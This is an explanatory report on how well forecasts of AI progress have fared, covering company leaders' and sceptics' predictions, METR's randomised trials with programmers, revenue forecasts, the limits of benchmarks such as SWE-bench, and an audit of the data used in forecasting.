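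The authors nevertheless changed their forecasts a lot. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, all the authors thought the system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research and offered no evidence on whether that would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in other fields.

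Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one based on staff reports gave mid-2028. They also reran their existing model, keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. That date is the least reliable, because only a few simulations happened to match METR's result and they had not yet worked out why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date.

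## Public predictions by company leaders and sceptics

Predictions about AI that company leaders and their critics make in interviews and posts reach far more people than any survey or timeline model, but few are precise enough to check. Of the checkable predictions, leaders' narrow claims about programming and mathematics came true on time or somewhat late, at least at the leading AI companies. Their claims about human-level AI have proved wrong or are not yet due. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2025, but he dismissed a forecast about mathematics that proved roughly correct.

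### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

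Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the most charitable reading, that he meant his own company's, and checked it a little over seven months after the prediction. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's figure closer to 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer repeated it back.

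In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic gave a firmer figure in October, stating in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic therefore passed 90% between 7 and 18 months after the forecast.

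In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, said AI wrote 10 to 20% of the code in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the transcript *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*. If that share rose to 50% in October at a steady rate in log-odds, and then kept the same pace, it reached 90% between about May and August 2026. This is only a rough estimate, because Schmidt and Redwood Research may have counted different things.

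For code in general, the prediction clearly missed its deadline. In late January 2026, more than four months after the deadline, another Fortune article (2026) put AI's share of code at 20 to 40% in most other businesses. The article still called the prediction largely true for Anthropic because Claude had written nearly all of a new product, but that product is only part of the company's output.

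That month, Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work. That range ends in January 2027.

### Musk and Altman on broader claims

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, because at the end of 2025 the best models still failed half the time on programming tasks that take a person about five hours. Musk had already moved the date in September 2025, when he expected the same milestone by 2026 (Storyboard18, 2025, *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

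Musk's new date is harder to judge, partly because he named no test for it. By autumn 2026 AI had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, which might count as being smarter than any one human in that field. But METR still found models weaker on tasks that require judgement.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) grades this as partly right. That seems fair, because programmers started handing work to agents, but Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at only 5.7% at the end of 2025, which is weak evidence of a material change in output. The word "may" also makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*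 reports that Altman later admitted he might have overestimated how fast AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs.

The deadlines for two of the broadest predictions have not yet passed. Gizmodo quotes Amodei as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It also quotes Altman as saying that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029.

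### Schmidt's forecasts and the sceptics' replies

In 2025, Schmidt made two forecasts with one-year deadlines. He made the first at a summit in Washington on 10 April, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He said that within a year AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" and match the best graduate students in mathematics. The part about programmers was wrong, as companies still employed most of them in April 2026.

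Schmidt's July forecast did much better. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), in an episode of 17 July, he said that world-class mathematicians "that are AI based" would probably emerge within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He reasoned that both subjects use a limited language and need no data from the physical world, so a developer can keep improving a model by using more electricity. This is probably the forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

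By the deadline of July 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Marcus himself called the result "Clearly impressive" in his May 2026 newsletter post, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Two days after the deadline, a model settled a problem that had been open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. Even if a strict judge waited for that proof before calling any AI a world-class mathematician, Schmidt's prediction was too early by less than two months, and Marcus was wrong to dismiss him.

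In 2026 Marcus objected that success on mathematical problems with checkable answers need not carry over to anything else. He had made a similar distinction before the results came in. His predictions for 2025 allowed that reasoning models might be very good where developers could generate high-quality training data, and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. But this distinction does not justify the phrase "pure fantasy", because mathematics is one of the subjects where such data are easiest to generate.

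In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains about other, less consistent sceptics, who deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, claim that nobody ever denied it. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. None of them seems to have written this down as a forecast, so it is hard to hold anyone to it.

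In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison's blog quoted Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". Litt also wrote that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear, and gave no date. Alpöge and Claude produced such a proof 16 months later. Litt's cautious statement can easily be mistaken for a failed prediction, but he had denied only that a proof was clearly in view.

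### Marcus's yearly predictions and wagers

Marcus has published dated predictions more regularly than most company leaders. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, sorted his list by high, medium and low confidence. Some of the predictions that can be checked are:

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence | High | Right |
| Agents far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly right, though they became useful to programmers |
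| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Right |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | Wrong |
| Perhaps no "GPT-5 level" leap | Low | Disputed |

The last verdict depends on what counts as a leap. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its time horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's, according to METR's figures. Many smaller releases came in between, so the improvement did not feel like a single jump. Marcus left the decision to "community consensus", but nobody measured it.

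Several of his other predictions were almost certain to come true. For example, he predicted that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and a handful of mistakes is enough to make that true. A forecast of how often models would make these mistakes would have been more informative.

Marcus also reviewed his earlier predictions and judged all seven of his main ones for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. Among them were predictions that there would be no robust solution to hallucinations and no massive advance. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year. But according to Epoch AI's index, the best models improved almost twice as fast from April 2024 as they had before.

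He also counted his 2022 prediction that "pure scaling" would run out as confirmed, citing comments by people in the industry. He may be right in a narrow sense, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and not just from larger models. But anyone who took the prediction to mean that AI would slow down was badly misled, because developers had another method for making progress.

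Marcus listed some mistakes of his own. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, and wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also wrote that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

In 2022 Musk said that artificial general intelligence would probably exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against this in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk did not reply. At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on how many of a list of tasks AI could do by the end of 2027.

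### Were company leaders only a little too early?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders were mostly the only group to expect progress too soon, and "only a little". By his rule of thumb, something they expected in six months would happen in six to 18. The actual time divided by the forecast time should then lie between 1 and 3. Five of the forecasts above are definite enough to test this as of early December 2026:

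| Forecast | Months allowed | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 | 10–14 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | 6 | 7–18 | 1.2–3 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, everywhere | 6 | More than 10 | Over 1.7 |
| Schmidt: most programmers replaced | 12 | More than 19 | Over 1.6 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 | More than 31 | Over 1.5 |

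The forecasts about mathematics and Anthropic's own code fit the rule, or very nearly do. The other three had not come true when last checked, but none has passed a ratio of 3, so they do not contradict the rule yet. The rule is loose enough that Musk's prediction could still fit if it came true in mid-2029.

"Only a little" also understates the error. The delay was only a year because the forecast covered just six months, but the predicted result took three times as long as stated. The proportional error was larger than that of METR's 2025 trend, which was too slow by a factor of about 1.8.

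For longer forecasts, applying the rule as a ratio gives a much later date than applying it as a delay of up to a year. Amodei predicted, up to three years ahead, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2027. Tripling that period gives the end of 2033, while adding a year gives the end of 2028. Todd's evidence comes from short forecasts, so it cannot show which method is right. Schmidt had made a similar correction on *Moonshots*. He thought the dates for superintelligence then popular in San Francisco, around 2026 or 2027, were too early by a factor of one and a half to two.

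### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report is more systematic, publishing predictions every year and grading them itself. Nathan Benaich, who leads it, runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits among its 69 predictions, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the 13 partial hits. Of the latest ten predictions, only two were hits and another five were partial hits.

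The forecasters argue that 50% is the wrong baseline because many of their predictions concern unusual events. This is reasonable, but they do not propose another one. They find that their misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. For example, in 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They graded this as a miss, but it happened later.

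Fewer than twenty of the 69 predictions are about what AI systems can do. The rest cover company deals, regulation, investment and chip makers, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well the authors predict capabilities. Although the authors are professional investors, their accuracy up to the 2024 edition, with half credit, was lower on investment (38%) than on research (63%).

Some grades are lenient. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the reason for each verdict, which makes it possible to check them:

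- The authors predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters. They scored a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated a way to train models that large.
- They predicted that a much smaller image model would match the record of 90.88%. They scored a hit for a model that reached 89.53%.
- They predicted that a certain type of AI agent would surpass people in complex games. They scored a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction".

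Counting these three as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%. One of the nine open predictions for the coming year is just "AGI 2027", with no definition, so the authors will have to decide what it meant when they grade it.

### Weaker evidence than a tournament

Most public predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Redwood Research read Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42 for the claim about Anthropic, but the 65% is Redwood's number. Amodei did give a probability for another prediction in the same talk. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years, which means March 2027 at the earliest.

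When predictions use vague terms, each side can judge a different claim. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus features this most prominently among the failed predictions in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, and in his list for 2025 he responded by predicting that AI would replace few if any radiologists. But Hinton's prediction was about how well the systems would perform, and hospitals might keep their radiologists even if it came true.

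Both sides also have something to gain from making particular predictions, whereas forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy whatever the outcome. Fortune (March 2025) noted that bold predictions from AI companies help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and that many researchers regard them as marketing. Redwood Research similarly says that Amodei had reasons to suggest that his forecast was right and that progress was fast. Marcus has a smaller stake in being sceptical, since his newsletter's 50,000 subscribers expect it of him.

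Selection may be the most serious problem. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive, collects only failed predictions, including Musk's for 2025. Todd, by contrast, credits Schmidt with foreseeing the advances in mathematics but does not weigh that against the failed forecast about programmers from three months earlier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, avoided the problem by publishing dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every year until 2050.

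## Forecasts of usefulness, and whether benchmark scores measure it

The respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 came close on most benchmark scores but expected AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. A model's usefulness to the people who pay for it is a separate question from its scores, and forecasts of usefulness have missed in both directions. Experts expected AI tools to make experienced programmers much faster in early 2025, but the tools slowed them down. Other forecasters then underestimated revenue two years running and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Most of them correctly expected little effect on total output and employment.

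### A randomised trial with programmers

METR tested how useful AI tools were in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so developers could not save the easy ones for AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

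Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time developers needed for tasks by nearly 40%. METR (2026) reports that tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, roughly twice the 60 minutes or so that the experts expected. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers also mistakenly believed AI was speeding them up.

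Benchmark results from the same months showed no sign of a slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had 50% time horizons of about one and two hours, which suggests that they could have done much of a programmer's daily work. But METR had measured those horizons against professionals who were new to each task, while the developers in the trial knew their projects well and had less to gain from help. The trial provides little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

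### The follow-up that developers avoided

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment. The table shows how AI changed the time per task, so negative numbers mean developers worked faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
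| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley says that posts presenting the second row as proof of an 18% productivity gain misread it. Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the whole experiment unreliable. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any problem that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

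An experiment can miss the time AI saves if developers don't submit the tasks it helps with. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so in ordinary work it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only those six tasks, the experiment finds no saving.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

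A reanalysis supports the idea that developers held back from the experiment the tasks where AI would help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help. But even 12% is modest, so a very large average benefit would have to come mostly from tasks and people outside the experiment.

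METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and the experiment would be less likely to detect an effect.

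METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. The experts may therefore have predicted a speedup too early, but nobody has shown a time saving of nearly 40% under controlled conditions. That figure is near the most favourable end of the returning developers' interval.

Later evidence of larger gains has no control group. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with it. Epoch AI studied OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its programming agent, by asking three AI models to estimate how long an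 experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change unaided. By their estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Both studies measure the amount of code, which can grow faster than its value if people take on extra tasks mainly because agents are good at them.

### Revenue, public concern and the economy

Most revenue forecasts use annualised revenue, which is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year. The main forecasts of AI's wider effects compare with the outcomes as follows:

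| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
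| AI Digest respondents: Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI checked whether a misread question or an outdated starting figure could explain the first miss. Respondents might have predicted total income for the year instead of the annualised rate at its end, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, only two clearly did so and nine clearly did not. The survey had also given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, when the correct figure for that December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

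The 2026 forecasts in the table come from Todd. The events in *AI 2027* have mostly arrived later than the scenario had them, but revenue is an exception, having grown faster than the scenario forecast. Todd's revenue forecast may be too high. His median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, $100 billion in July would become roughly $190 to $220 billion by the end of December.

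The forecast of public concern was much too high. The median respondent expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise by about 1.6 percentage points from about 0.4%, but it rose by only about 0.2 points. Some who gave forecasts above 5% expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number. The question can also miss concern about AI, because a person can worry a great deal about it and still name prices or immigration first.

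Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and he reports that none has appeared. The forecast deserves only modest credit, because these quantities move slowly and it was close to predicting no change. The lack of a large effect is consistent with the surprise in AI companies' revenue. Even $100 billion a year, much of it from customers abroad, is only about 0.3% of US output, so revenue can grow several times faster than forecast before it has much effect on national statistics.

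### What a passing test leaves out

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, can overstate or understate a model's ability. They can overstate it because the problems come from public projects whose maintainers have already fixed them, so the answers are online and can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, which earns them credit whether or not they could have solved the problems themselves.

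Faulty tests have the opposite effect. Some of the hard problems in OpenAI's audit have tests that reject working code because it differs from the original fix in a detail that isn't in the task description. Being better at programming doesn't raise a model's score on such a problem, but having seen the original fix might. Forecasting the score therefore partly means forecasting how much of the benchmark will leak into models' training data and when its owners will repair it.

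Even a fair test checks only whether the code behaves correctly. A maintainer also has to read the code, keep it working and fit it into the rest of the project. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some participants in METR's second experiment also said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they used AI.

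A constant discount of this kind would not matter much to a forecaster. If maintainers accepted two-thirds of all passing changes, a model whose score rose from 40% to 80% would still produce twice as much acceptable work. The discount would matter more if developers trained models specifically to pass tests, because the accepted share might then fall as the score rose.

The choice of tasks can make progress look faster than it is across work in general. METR (2026) explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Such benchmarks concentrate on the abilities that are about to improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that benchmark tasks also tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. Epoch AI says the same of RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems give quick,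 clear feedback and seldom involve several jobs at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

METR applied its time-horizon method to other kinds of work. It found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 12-hour software horizon would therefore have a horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every 4.3 months, visual computer use would be only about two to two and a half years behind software. According to METR's note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR also mentions OpenAI's finding that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate, a result METR's researcher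 could not explain.

### Work inside the AI companies

Since November 2026, OpenAI has published figures on its own staff's work in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Two computer-based jobs at the same company can therefore differ more in difficulty for an agent than the length of the tasks would suggest.

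A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of at most about three hours. METR's November figure was about a working week, more than ten times as long. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best models anywhere on 1 September. Naam's main comparison uses matching models, which narrows the gap to factors of 33 and 41.

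The 80% comparison is especially sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. METR checks that people can complete its tasks, but an employee may ask an agent to do something impossible or leave out necessary information. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That could shrink the measured horizon to minutes even for a model that handles most reasonable requests lasting several hours. Impossible requests affect the 50% comparison less, so its gap of a factor of about ten is more reliable than the 80% comparison's gap of 33 or more.

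If the gap stays at a factor of 33, the trend would still predict progress on real work, but with a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, the delay is getting longer. But OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed had doubled from 23% in March, which is fast progress. Four to seven months of data from one company are too little to show whether the delay is constant or growing.

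### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 report included tasks that had no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are evidence against using the time horizon to measure research ability in general, because choosing what to test is a large part of research. They also fit the pattern that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer, since it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile.

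Models have improved at this kind of work too. METR rates the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Two verbal ratings are not enough to extrapolate a trend, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the models' poor results on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards such tasks but said much more work was needed.

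### An audit of the evidence

The forecasting record has weaknesses even for abilities that are easy to test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of those data up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems it covers, 43 have estimates of training compute and 26 have METR time horizons, but only seven have both. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights has a METR horizon. Forecasts of time horizons from compute can therefore use only seven of these systems, and companies' decisions about what to disclose largely determined which seven.

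A second difficulty is that revising a benchmark can distort the measured rate of progress. The audit compared seven models on METR's original tasks and on the larger set from January 2026. One doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% range 1.02 to 1.39). Seven models are too few to measure this distortion well. By the audit's calculation, detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

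Much of the evidence also comes from METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample (73%). Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. If METR's tasks or methods have a consistent bias, more results from METR will not reveal it. The 73% probably overstates the dependence on METR, because the 52 results match two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 58%. The sample is also incomplete, because its systems and records were chosen for the analysis originally planned for the audit.

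The audit recommends that forecasters state which version of a test they mean, how they link it to earlier versions and how far their sources depend on one another. It does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. It reviews 16 other kinds of measurement, including field experiments and the cost of getting a result, and finds no single number that could replace them all.

### Obstacles that fell, and what revenue can show

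The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has summed up the sceptical view by saying that models become more impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the results for 2025 largely support him, except possibly on revenue. Even respondents who expected faster progress than almost anyone else predicted too little revenue, which suggests that customers found more uses for AI than those respondents had foreseen.

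People have also named obstacles that disappeared soon afterwards. Some expected a lack of creativity to hold AI back in advanced mathematics, about a year before AI proved major open theorems in 2026. This history is a good reason to doubt claims that a current weakness is permanent, but a weaker reason to expect any particular weakness to disappear on schedule, because lists of past obstacles leave out those that remain, such as unreliability outside a few kinds of work. Mathematics was also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check the proofs.

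Revenue has the advantage that it comes from people spending money on their own problems, not on tasks a researcher chose. But it measures what customers think AI is worth, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it slowed them down. Revenue can also grow without the model becoming more useful to each customer, as when four times as many companies buy the same service at the same price. Mistaken enthusiasm is less likely to explain customers who keep paying more over several years, and growth from $6.4 billion to over $100 billion in about a year and a half makes it hard to argue that models have improved only on tests. Still, revenue cannot show how much more work gets done. To measure that, forecasters still depend on experiments like METR's, which have become harder to run as more people refuse to work without AI.
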